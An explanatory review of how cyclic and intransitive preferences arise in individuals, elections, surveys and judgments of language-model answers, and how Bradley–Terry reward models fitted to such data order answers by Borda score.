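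*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* applies a test of weak stochastic transitivity to the same 54 datasets. Three datasets violated it significantly, but none of those three significantly violated the polytope's constraints. They could be cases of Condorcet's paradox within one person, but chance would produce about as many significant violations. Another 34 datasets satisfied both conditions outright, so they needed no test.

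These results make widespread, strongly cyclic preferences unlikely among the students, because such preferences would usually violate the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of probabilities at random from outside the polytope, and their test rejected 76.6% of them with 20 simulated choices per pair. But many of these sets lie far from the polytope, so this figure does not apply to populations just outside it. An earlier study of animals also found some evidence against transitivity. The choices of four of its 12 birds significantly violated the polytope's constraints, far more than chance would explain.

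The reanalysis also shows why counting cycles is a poor way to measure inconsistency. Suppose someone compares every pair of numbers from 0 to 101 by size but reverses one pair. Reversing 0 and 2 creates one cycle of three, and reversing 0 and 101 creates 100. In the experiment, one student's choices among the equal-value gambles formed cycles in 49 of 200 triples, about as many as coin tossing would produce. Coin tossing gives every pair a probability of one half, which is the centre of the polytope, and this student's choice probabilities fitted the polytope perfectly. The student with the significant violations had only 29 cyclic triples for Tversky's gambles.

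### Birnbaum's objections

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, rejects both tests. One objection is that they assume a person's choices are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Birnbaum cites experiments in which people systematically violated this assumption. The tests gain simplicity from it. A participant who compares five gambles in all ten pairs can produce 1,024 patterns of choices, and describing how often each pattern occurs takes 1,023 parameters in general but only ten if the choices are independent.

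Such violations can make a test overconfident. If a person compares a pair 20 times over four sessions and keeps one ranking throughout each session, the 20 choices provide only as much information about how the rankings vary as four independent choices would. Regenwetter and colleagues tried to avoid this by placing unrelated gambles between the comparisons. This makes earlier answers harder to remember, but a preference can still last all day.

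Birnbaum's other objection, which would apply even with unlimited data, is that averaging can hide cyclic individuals as easily as it can create a cycle among consistent ones. Suppose half of a population always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half always has the opposite preferences. Every pooled probability is then one half. The data satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, and they look exactly like data from a population spread evenly over all six rankings, even though everyone's preferences are cyclic.

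Birnbaum gives an example without ties. One third of the participants have one cyclic preference, one third have its reverse, and one third rank the options ABC. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 2/3. The pool satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity, although two thirds of the participants have cyclic preferences.

People whose own preferences are cyclic can also produce a pooled cycle that looks like Condorcet's. If 60% have the first cyclic preference and 40% have its reverse, each step of the loop has a probability of 0.6, and the total of 1.8 satisfies the triangle inequality. A population of strict rankers gives the same result if 80% are spread evenly over ABC, BCA and CAB and 20% over the reverse rankings. Anonymous comparisons of single pairs could not tell these two populations apart, however many were collected. One complete triple would be enough,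 because every triple from the first population is a cycle and none from the second is.

### The true-and-error model

People make mistakes when judging real triples, so Birnbaum uses repeated judgments to estimate how often. The true-and-error model assumes that each person has a fixed preference on every pair and reports the wrong one with probability e, independently each time. A person who judges the same pair twice gives different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option they prefer. If 18% of people switch, e must be 10%, assuming it is below one half.

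For three pairs, the model has eight possible preference patterns, six of which are rankings and two of which are cycles. Let p_t be the share of people whose true pattern is t, and let e_i be the error rate on pair i. The probability that a randomly chosen person gives pattern s on both occasions is

P(s, s) = Σ_t p_t × Π_i m_i(s,t)

where m_i(s,t) is (1 − e_i)² if s and t agree on pair i, and e_i² if they disagree. Similar formulas cover people who give different patterns on the two occasions. There are 64 combinations of first and second patterns, and the model explains their frequencies with eight shares and three error rates. To test whether everyone is transitive, one sets the shares of the two cyclic patterns to zero and checks whether the fit becomes significantly worse.

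Birnbaum applied the model to an experiment by Butler and Pogrebna, in which 100 people judged 11 triples of gambles twice. In the fourth triple, each gamble had three equally likely prizes. A paid £15, £15 or £3, B paid £10 every time, and C paid £27, £5 or £5. If the draws are independent, the winning probabilities are the same as in the earlier example of five-star ratings, so A usually pays more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. Butler and Pogrebna expected cyclic preferences from people who choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more.

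Many participants did have cyclic preferences, but mostly in the opposite direction. They chose B over A, A over C and C over B. For three of the 11 triples, Birnbaum found convincing evidence of this cycle.

| Triple | People who gave this cycle both times | Estimated share who truly held it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 of 100 | 51% | 40–62% |
| 7 | 12 of 100 | 34% | 19–52% |
| 10 | 17 of 100 | 38% | 24–59% |

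The estimates are higher than the counts because a person with a cyclic preference must give six answers without a mistake to show the same cycle twice. In triple 10, the estimated error rates were 10%, 11% and 24%, so such a person would do this only 37% of the time.

A model that allowed only transitive preferences was rejected at the 1% level in eight of the 11 triples. On average across all 11, an estimated 18% of people had this cyclic preference. Birnbaum considers this small but higher than in earlier studies of similar choices. The direction of the cycle fits regret theory better. In that theory, large differences between what people get and what they could have had count disproportionately. The gambles were designed to produce cycles, so the 18% figure doesn't show how often annotators have cyclic preferences about ordinary answers.

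The estimate for triple 4 is also the least secure of the three, because the model fits those data badly. The model predicts that as many people will switch to a pattern as away from it, but 33 people gave the cycle only in the first round and 13 gave it only in the second. Participants ranked the three gambles between rounds, which may have changed their preferences. Triples 7 and 10 do not have this problem.

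Regenwetter and colleagues object more generally to models that treat all variation as error. Estimated error rates sometimes exceed 25%, and a person who chooses each option about half the time may want different things at different times. The true-and-error model counts a change of mind between the two rounds as an error. More repetitions can help to separate errors from changes of preference. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, and fitted the model to each person separately. Disagreement within a session suggests error, and a lasting difference between sessions suggests a change of preference. Few annotation projects could collect this much data for more than a small sample of their prompts.

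### Testing whether one score per option is enough

Other tests detect any departure from a single set of scores, whether or not the majorities form a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split each set of comparisons into a score part and a cyclic part. Their method is for numerical outcomes, such as the goal difference in a football match, but they explain that the same split can be applied to log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model. For three options, the cyclic part adds one third of the cycle sum to each step of the loop.

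A population can have a large cyclic part without having a cycle. The next table compares two populations of ABC, BCA and CAB rankers.

| Shares of ABC, BCA and CAB | Log-odds of A over C from scores | Amount the cyclic part subtracts | p(A,C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 25%, 20% | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 45%, 30%, 25% | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The cyclic part is slightly larger in the first population, but only the second has a cycle, because its scores favour A over C less strongly.

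In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) test whether the cyclic part is zero. They find the scores that fit best, square the gap between each pair's average outcome and its predicted outcome, and add up the squares, weighted by the number of comparisons. If the total is larger than random noise would produce, scores alone cannot explain the data. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cycles, the test detected the misfit 82% of the time. Kendall and Babington Smith's 1940 test, which counts cyclic triples, detected it 8% of the time. Part of the advantage comes from using the size of each outcome as well as its direction. Singh and Davidov only sketch a version for forced choices and describe a fully satisfactory one as an open problem.

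Their results also show that the test has no power if the compared pairs never form a loop, because some set of scores then fits the averages perfectly. This happens when a dataset compares only two responses per prompt, unless some responses can be matched across prompts. If each pair is compared only once, the test cannot separate noise from a cyclic part unless one knows the amount of noise or which items to suspect.

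Detecting a misfit is also easier than finding out which options cause it. In each of nine seasons of American professional basketball, Singh and Davidov rejected the hypothesis that a single set of team strengths explained the results. But a team that belonged to a cycle in one season had only a 51% chance of belonging to one in the next, compared with 39% for other teams. In one season of English football, where each pair of teams met only twice, they found three cyclic triples with their selection method and none with the lasso, a standard alternative.

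### How many individuals could be cyclic

If the same people judge all three pairs, the pooled probabilities limit the share of people whose choices are cyclic. Let S be the sum p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A). A person whose choices follow a ranking contributes at most 2 to S, and a person whose choices form a cycle contributes at most 3. If S is above 2, the share of people with cyclic choices must be at least S − 2. That share can be at most 1 minus the difference between the largest and smallest of the three probabilities.

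For the 45/30/25 population, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.55. They sum to 2, so the lower limit on the share of people with cyclic preferences, in either direction, is zero. The upper limit is 80%. The 45/30/25 population is at the lower limit because it contains only strict rankers. A population at the upper limit can produce the same probabilities if 55% have the cyclic preference, 25% have its reverse, 15% rank the options ABC and 5% rank them BAC.

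The lower limit can be far below the actual share of people who give cyclic answers, as Butler and Pogrebna's fourth triple shows. In the first round, 77% of participants chose B over A, 85% chose A over C and 75% chose C over B. These shares add up to 2.37, so at least 37% of participants must have given cyclic answers, and 59% actually did. In the second round, the shares were 66%, 59% and 50%. They add up to 1.75, which strict rankers alone could produce, and because C and B tied, there was no clear pooled cycle. Yet 57% of participants gave cyclic answers, 39% in one direction and 18% in the other.

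Having each annotator judge all three pairs would narrow the range far more than collecting additional anonymous comparisons. With 100 annotators in the 45/30/25 example, the mostly cyclic population would produce about 80 cyclic triples. The strict rankers would produce none, or about nine if they made mistakes on 10% of their comparisons.

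## How often cycles appear in votes, surveys and judgments of language-model output

Ranked ballots are useful for finding pooled cycles because a voter who ranks the candidates cannot submit a cyclic preference, so any cycle in the totals must come from combining voters. But in most elections voters mark only one choice, so their ballots don't show how they rank the other candidates. Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, cites a 2014 review by Van Deemen that found only 47 empirical studies of Condorcet's paradox, covering 265 elections. Van Deemen concluded that the practical importance of the paradox was still unsettled. Researchers have since made much larger counts.

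### Ranked ballots

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four collections of ranked ballots for a Condorcet winner.

| Ballots | Elections or polls | Average number of options | Average number of voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Small online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 26.4% |

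(The averages for the online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner.)

*An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 elections. Ties aside, an election without a Condorcet winner must contain a cycle. The number of elections with cycles may be slightly higher, because losing candidates can form a cycle among themselves even when another candidate beats them all.

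The 26.4% figure for the online polls is harder to interpret. With so few voters, ties are common, and a tie, like a cycle, can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. If 32 people vote on a pair that splits opinion evenly, the chance of an exact tie is 14%. Small groups also produce cycles by chance, so the figure is weak evidence about the populations the voters came from.

Both American cycles were very weak. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with five candidates and roughly 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Over all 10,000 voters, these margins give pooled probabilities of about 0.511, 0.504 and 0.501. In a 2022 Oakland school board race with three candidates, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director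 Election* (2023) describes this as the first documented cycle in an election where voters could rank every candidate. In theory, voters who strictly rank the candidates could produce a cycle with a two-thirds majority at every step, far larger than any majority in either election.

Cycles are more common in some rankings outside politics. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers sources that include cycling races, Formula 1 seasons and comparisons of cities. Across the whole collection, 86% of the elections have a strong Condorcet winner, which beats every other option, and 8% have only a weak one, which loses to none but ties with at least one. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to another, so there must be a cycle. For the city rankings, the figures are 37% and 28%, so the remaining 35% must contain a cycle.

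### Surveys and film ratings

Surveys often ask people to rate politicians or parties, and researchers can turn each person's ratings into a ranking with ties. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) does this for 253 national elections in 59 countries. Song used monthly German surveys from 1977 to 2019, each covering four to 21 politicians. Song also reports a count by Mattei, who used Netflix users' ratings to compare films.

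| What people rated | Sets of three | People | Cyclic sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties and presidential candidates | 8,099 | about 1,730 per survey | 5 (0.06%) |
| German politicians | 181,579 | about 930 per survey | 206 (0.11%) |
| Netflix films | all those in three samples of 2,000 films with enough raters | more than 350 per set | 0.04% to 0.06% |

These rates are roughly a hundred times lower than the 8.8% that impartial culture predicts for large populations. Some of the observed cycles may also be sampling error. Barbaro and Kurella found only one election in which a cycle left no Condorcet winner, the 2011 presidential election in Peru. When they drew 10,000 new samples from the Peruvian respondents, 74% of the samples had no cycle. After they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups, none of the samples had a cycle.

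Polls that ask people to compare options in pairs have produced a few more cycles. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll that asked Danish voters to choose between pairs of possible prime ministers. Song mentions a 2015 American poll on head-to-head contests between four potential Republican presidential candidates, three of whom formed a cycle. Such questions resemble the comparisons that AI developers collect, but unlike a ranking, they allow a respondent's answers to be inconsistent. Barbaro and Kurella conclude from earlier research that only two national elections probably had a cycle: Denmark's in 1994 and the United States' in 2016.

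Barbaro and Kurella use the 2017 Dutch election to explain why close results rarely turn into cycles. In their survey, D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so reversing the first two results would create a cycle. Those margins are only 15 and 8, but chance is unlikely to reverse both. The only strict ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last, and only 50 of the 938 respondents held it. A new respondent with any other strict ranking would widen at least one of the two margins.

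This ranking is rare because D66 lies between the other two parties on the left–right scale. Across all the surveys, the distance between a respondent and a party on that scale explains about half the variation in ratings. Respondents rank the middle party last rarely enough to prevent almost all cycles, even though preferences are not strictly single-peaked and describing the ratings well takes two or three dimensions in most surveys.

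Song's data suggest another reason, which does not depend on political parties. The politician with the higher median rating won the majority in all but 213 of the 41,512 pairs whose medians differed. In those 213 pairs, the medians were within one point of each other on an 11-point scale. A cycle requires either three politicians with the same median or at least one who beats someone with a higher median. Clear differences in general popularity therefore make cycles unlikely, even when individuals disagree widely.

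### From candidates to written answers

These low rates do not apply directly to answers written by a language model. Liu and colleagues point out that research on elections deals mostly with few candidates and many voters. A model can write any number of answers to the same prompt, and the number of sets of three grows much faster than the number of answers. The German surveys averaged about 11 politicians each and contained one cycle for every five surveys. At the same rate of 0.11%, about 180 of the 161,700 sets of three in a hundred answers would be cyclic.

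Cycles could also occur at a higher rate in judgments of language-model output than in elections. Parties compete along familiar lines of conflict, and voters have years to form an opinion of them. Answers to a request for advice may differ in accuracy, length, tone and caution, with no single scale that makes one of them the natural compromise. Answers from the same model may also be about equally good, which would remove the differences in popularity that prevent most cycles among politicians.

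Films do not lie on a left–right scale either, yet their cycle rate was even lower than that of German politicians. Films differ widely in general appeal, and people partly choose which ones to watch. Broad agreement should likewise prevent a cycle when one answer is correct and another is nonsense. Election data are therefore a better guide to prompts with clearly better and worse answers than to prompts where good answers suit different people.

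### Human comparisons of written answers

Few comparable counts of cycles exist for human judgments of language-model answers, because preference datasets rarely contain the comparisons needed to find them. Finding a cycle in a population's preferences requires three answers to the same prompt, with many people comparing each of the three pairs.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled *LFQA-HP-1M*, one of the largest public preference datasets, with 1.3 million human preferences on 300,000 questions that call for long answers. Each record contains a question, two answers and one preference. Jahan and colleagues tested whether model judges were transitive on these questions, but not whether the humans were.

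Most of the source material comes from SHP-2, a collection of discussions on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Its preferences are based on votes, and comment A counts as better than comment B if A appeared later but has a higher score. If the scores come from a single point in time, these preferences cannot form a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The absence of cycles in such data therefore doesn't show whether readers' direct comparisons contain any.

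Chatbot Arena contains direct comparisons in 33,000 conversations. But when people compare only two answers to a prompt, those answers cannot form a cycle.

Even when all three pairs are compared, one judgment per pair reveals little about whether the majorities form a cycle. If 45% of annotators rank the options ABC, 30% BCA and 25% CAB, the majorities do form a cycle, and three picks made by different annotators would form one 32% of the time. If the shares are 55%, 25% and 20%, the majorities are transitive, but the picks would still form a cycle 30% of the time. In either population, a single annotator with a strict ranking who judged all three pairs would never produce a cycle. Reliably detecting the majority cycle in the first population would take hundreds of judgments on its closest pair, whereas a typical project spreads its budget over many prompts.

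A dataset of jokes that Chawla and colleagues describe comes somewhat closer, with five annotators for each pair. But each of its 4,030 jokes appears in only 14 pairs. If the pairs were chosen at random, about 370 of the nearly 11 billion possible sets of three jokes would, on average, have all three pairs judged. Five annotators are also too few to separate a cycle from noise. If three jokes were equally funny and different people judged each pair, the majorities would form a cycle a quarter of the time, ignoring ties.

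Data cleaning can remove cycles before anyone counts them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process for preparing reward-model data that looks for inconsistent groups of labels on similar prompts and responses. If the labels form a cycle that contradicts a reward model checked against human-verified data, the process corrects some of them or gives them less weight. This is sensible if the cycle comes from mistakes, but it removes evidence of real disagreement if the cycle comes from pooling consistent annotators.

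Complete rankings would be more useful. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) presents the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements intended to express a group's shared views. In the study, which had 5,734 participants, group members ranked four candidate statements, and the system chose one by the Schulze method, a voting rule that can still select a winner when majorities form a cycle. These rankings allow a direct count of cycles within each group, but they are less informative about the wider population because different groups ranked different statements.

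### Cycles from single model judges

Researchers have tested language models for cycles much more often than they have tested people, because models can compare every pair of answers cheaply. A cycle in a single model's judgments is like inconsistency in one annotator, so it does not show how a pool of people would choose.

Jahan and colleagues tested three models released in 2024 and 2025. They asked each model to make every judgment three times and kept the majority answer. The rate of transitivity violations was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

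Their definition excludes cases in which the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle. For example, if B beats both A and C, the result of A against C cannot complete a cycle. If the reported rates cover only the remaining cases, a judge that chose at random would produce cycles in 50% of them, compared with 25% of all sets of three. The order in which the answers are presented may explain some of the violations. Swapping the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about two percentage points but barely changed that of GPT-4o.

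An average rate can hide large differences between prompts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four model judges on eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. For the worst document, Mistral Small 3.1's judgments were cyclic in 17 of the 56 possible sets of three summaries (30.4%). Coin tossing would produce 14 cyclic sets on average, and the maximum is 20. Documents with many cycles tended to have summaries of similar quality.

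*Who can we trust?* (2026) also found that cycle rates varied widely between models and between aspects of a summary. Its method for combining several model judges estimates each judge's reliability, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the judges' freedom from cycles. For this purpose, cycles are a sign of a poor judge, but a low cycle rate does not guarantee a good one, since a judge that always preferred the longer summary would have no cycles.

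### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that even a single model's cycles may come from pooling. A language model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from feedback by many annotators. Its answers might therefore follow different consistent orderings on different occasions.

Seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, compared pairs of items in four tasks. Depending on the task, they had to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the American city with more inhabitants, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. The models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, and the options were labelled with random letters.

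The first test asks whether one score per item, plus independent noise from a single distribution, can explain the choices. Such a model must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues arrange each set of three by Borda score, an item's average probability of winning, with A highest and C lowest. They then average the following shortfall over all the sets of three:

max{max[p(A,B), p(B,C)] − p(A,C), 0}

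Random variation alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, they fit an increasing curve that converts the difference between two Borda scores into a choice probability, then simulate 1,000 datasets from it. This avoids assuming the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, but it substitutes differences in Borda scores for differences in the underlying scores, an approximation they justify for scores that are close together.

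The models' shortfalls were larger than the simulations predicted in nearly every case. This was also true when Chawla and colleagues kept the instructions and the order of the options fixed, so variation in these cannot fully explain the result. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The smallest excess is statistically significant but has almost no practical importance.

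Preferences can violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle, as in the earlier pool of 60% ABC and 40% BCA rankers. Chawla and colleagues give one example of a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But their test measures the size of the shortfalls, not the number of cycles, so its results are not comparable with the cycle rates of model judges.

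They next fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry components, each with its own scores and guessing rate. The table gives the effective number of components, where 1 means a single ordering.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
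| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.)

Several components do not always reflect several sets of values. City populations have correct answers, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two components and 41st in the largest component. Denver is the 19th largest American city. Chawla and colleagues attribute such results to persistent confusion about particular items.

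The mixture also fails to explain some of the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, its effective number of components is 1.00, yet the choices in all eight violated strong transitivity by more than the simulations predicted. These violations may have a cause other than a mixture of Bradley–Terry orderings, or the fitting method may have missed smaller components.

A more flexible model almost always fits the data better, so Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions for unseen pairs. They divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the results in each group using models fitted to the other four. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as one set of Bradley–Terry scores, with or without guessing. It helped most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. It helped little or not at all on jokes and city populations, even though it had found several components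 for most models. These results are good evidence that one ordering is too simple for some tasks, but weaker evidence that every component is a real, separate ordering.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several orderings from a single ordering with noise correlated across items. They also have no independent confirmation that the components exist inside the models, and suggest looking for evidence in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

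They fitted the same mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine experiment, using scenarios with one person on each side. It found three components:

- The largest, with 59% of the comparisons, protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals.
- The second, with 26%, protects law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women.
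- The third, with 15%, has no clear relation to the ordering of Gemma 4 31B, which broadly agrees with the largest human component.

Because the model assigns a component to each comparison without tracking who made it, these percentages are not shares of people. Chawla and colleagues report the test of strong transitivity only for the language models, so their human results show substantial disagreement but not a pooled cycle. If all three components were strict rankings, the one with 59% would decide every pair and a cycle would be impossible. But a cycle is possible even when one component has a majority if the components include random errors, as in the earlier example of two noisy groups.

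## What a single reward score does with cyclic comparisons

A reward model fitted to a pooled cycle gives each answer a single score, so its scores must contradict at least one majority. The scores depend on how large each majority is, which pairs developers collected and which features the model uses to compute them.

### What scores can represent

Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, scores can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. This is the earlier link between scores and weak stochastic transitivity, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another function of the scores would not let the scores match a cycle.

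Matching the pooled probabilities is harder than matching the majorities. Bradley–Terry scores can match the probabilities only if the cycle sum is zero for every loop. This condition is also sufficient if every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. One way to construct the scores is to give any one answer a score of 0 and every other answer its log-odds against that answer. These scores reproduce every pooled probability exactly if all loops of three have a cycle sum of zero.

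In the equal cycle, where three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. For the 45/30/25 population, it is 2.15. A Bradley–Terry model can only approximate the preferences in either case.

### How the fit orders the answers

Maximum likelihood picks the closest approximation. Let q(X,Y) be the share of all comparisons that pit X against Y. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to r(X) to zero gives, for every answer X,

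Σ_Y q(X,Y) [p(X,Y) − σ(r(X) − r(Y))] = 0

The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for each answer, even if it gets the individual pairs wrong.

Now suppose that developers sample all pairs of n answers equally often. Comparing X with itself would give a probability of one half in both the data and the model, so one can add that term to both sides:

Σ_Y σ(r(X) − r(Y)) = 1/2 + (n − 1) × Borda score of X

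The sum on the left now runs over all n answers and is the same increasing function of r(X) for every answer X, so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result, which explains much of what reward models do with inconsistent majorities.

In the equal cycle, each answer beats one rival with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. All three Borda scores are one half, so the fitted rewards are tied and the model predicts an even split on every pair. Its average loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A model that predicted the pooled probabilities exactly would have a loss of 0.637, so using a single score adds 0.057 nats per comparison.

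In the 45/30/25 population, the Borda scores are 0.575 for A, 0.525 for B and 0.400 for C. The fitted rewards are about 0.20, 0.07 and −0.27, which put the answers in the order ABC.

| Comparison | Pooled choice probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| B with C | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| A with C | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The model predicts that 62% of annotators prefer A to C, when 55% prefer C. It also underestimates the other two majorities. The error is about 17 percentage points on every pair because the model must match the actual total number of wins for each of A, B and C. If it predicts too few wins for A against B, it must predict equally many extra wins for A against C, and the errors for B and C must cancel in the same way.

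The problem is hard to see from accuracy. The fitted model correctly predicts 63% of individual picks on average, and no model could do better than 67% on this population. A developer who saw 63% could easily attribute the shortfall to noisy labels.

In this example the fit contradicts only the weakest majority, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose 40% of annotators rank the answers ABC, 20% BCA and 40% CAB. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so the fitted order is ACB. No annotator holds that order, and it agrees with only one of the three majorities, the preference for A over B.

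A poor fit is not evidence of a cycle either. The next table gives the smallest possible excess loss, which is the loss above that of a model that predicts the pooled probabilities exactly.

| Shares of ABC, BCA and CAB | Majorities form a cycle | Cycle sum | Smallest excess loss (nats per comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | yes | 2.08 | 0.057 |
| 45%, 30%, 25% | yes | 2.15 | 0.058 |
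| 55%, 25%, 20% | no | 2.28 | 0.061 |

The population without a cycle has the worst fit, although its fitted rewards still follow the majorities.

### A Condorcet winner can lose without a cycle

The Borda order can contradict the majorities even when those majorities are transitive. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But across all five people, red wins seven of its ten comparisons, blue wins six and green wins two. A reward model fitted to all these comparisons gives red the highest score and predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

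The comparisons with green put red ahead of blue, although nobody ranks green first. Everyone prefers red to green, so red gets five wins against green, while blue gets only three. If the developer had never collected comparisons with green, blue would have come first.

*Jackpot!* calls the result counterintuitive, but there is a reason to prefer red. Two of the five people rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says Borda scoring favours such consensus options, and suggests that this may be one reason aligned models can feel like "the safe average". Under Borda scoring, a Condorcet winner can miss first place but never comes last. By definition it beats every rival with probability above one half, so its Borda score is also above one half, while the average Borda score is exactly one half.

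### One label for each pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well in practice despite majority failures of this kind. Developers usually collect only one label per comparison, so each observed probability is 0 or 1. If every pair of answers has exactly one label, an answer's Borda score is the fraction of the other answers that it beats, so an answer that beats all the others must have the highest score. If the labels form a ranking, the fitted scores put the answers in the same order, although these scores grow without bound unless something limits them.

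This result is correct, but its "majority" for each pair is one person's choice. Suppose a developer picks a different member of the colour group at random to judge each pair. Red always beats green. Blue beats both red and green, and so comes first, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Red beats blue, and so comes first, with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle and the scores tie. The reward model is faithful to the labels every time, yet it puts red first more often than blue, even though most of the group prefers blue to red.

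Generalisation weakens the guarantee further. A reward model learns from many similar prompts, and if it gives corresponding answers similar scores across those prompts, it averages over the people who labelled them. One label on each of a thousand near-identical comparisons gives about the same fit as a thousand labels on one comparison, so the scores again follow the Borda order.

When each comparison has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing those labels with the majority label. The fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat. In the colour example, blue beats two others, red beats one and green beats none, so blue correctly comes first.

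In the 45/30/25 population, however, each answer beats one rival and loses to the other. Majority voting turns the winning probabilities of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.55 all into 1, so the three fitted scores tie. It also makes close calls look certain, which matters when few people vote. With five annotators per pair, the majority favors A over C 41% of the time, even though 55% of the population prefers C.

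### How the choice of pairs decides the order

So far every pair has appeared equally often. If the pooled probabilities fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, the same scores fit any selection of pairs, and extra comparisons only make the estimates more precise. When cycle sums are not zero, the scores depend on which pairs are compared and how often.

Suppose a developer studies the equal cycle but never compares A with C. The remaining two pairs contain no loop, so a Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly, with odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C. It then predicts odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 4/5, when the true probability is 1/3. Which answer ranks first depends on which comparison is missing. The model ranks the answers ABC without A against C, CAB without B against C, and BCA without A against B.

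The fit also produces a ranking when one pair is compared less often than the others, even if it isn't missing. If comparisons of A with C are half as common as those of each other pair, the fitted probability that A beats C is 0.58. Even a tiny shortage of these comparisons puts A first and C last, because the scores in the equal cycle are exactly tied when every pair is compared equally often.

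Developers usually draw both answers in a pair from a language model, which writes some answers more often than others. The same derivation then gives a weighted Borda score, in which each rival counts in proportion to how often the model writes it. An answer scores well if it beats common answers, even if it loses to rare ones.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that adding similar options can change the winner under Borda scoring. For example, if we add a slightly reworded copy of C to the options for the 45/30/25 population, and annotators split evenly between C and its copy, A's Borda score falls from 0.575 to 0.533 because A loses to both versions of C. B's score rises from 0.525 to 0.600, which puts B first even though no annotator's ranking of A, B and C has changed. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*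 (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Procaccia and colleagues that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make it robust to near-duplicates.

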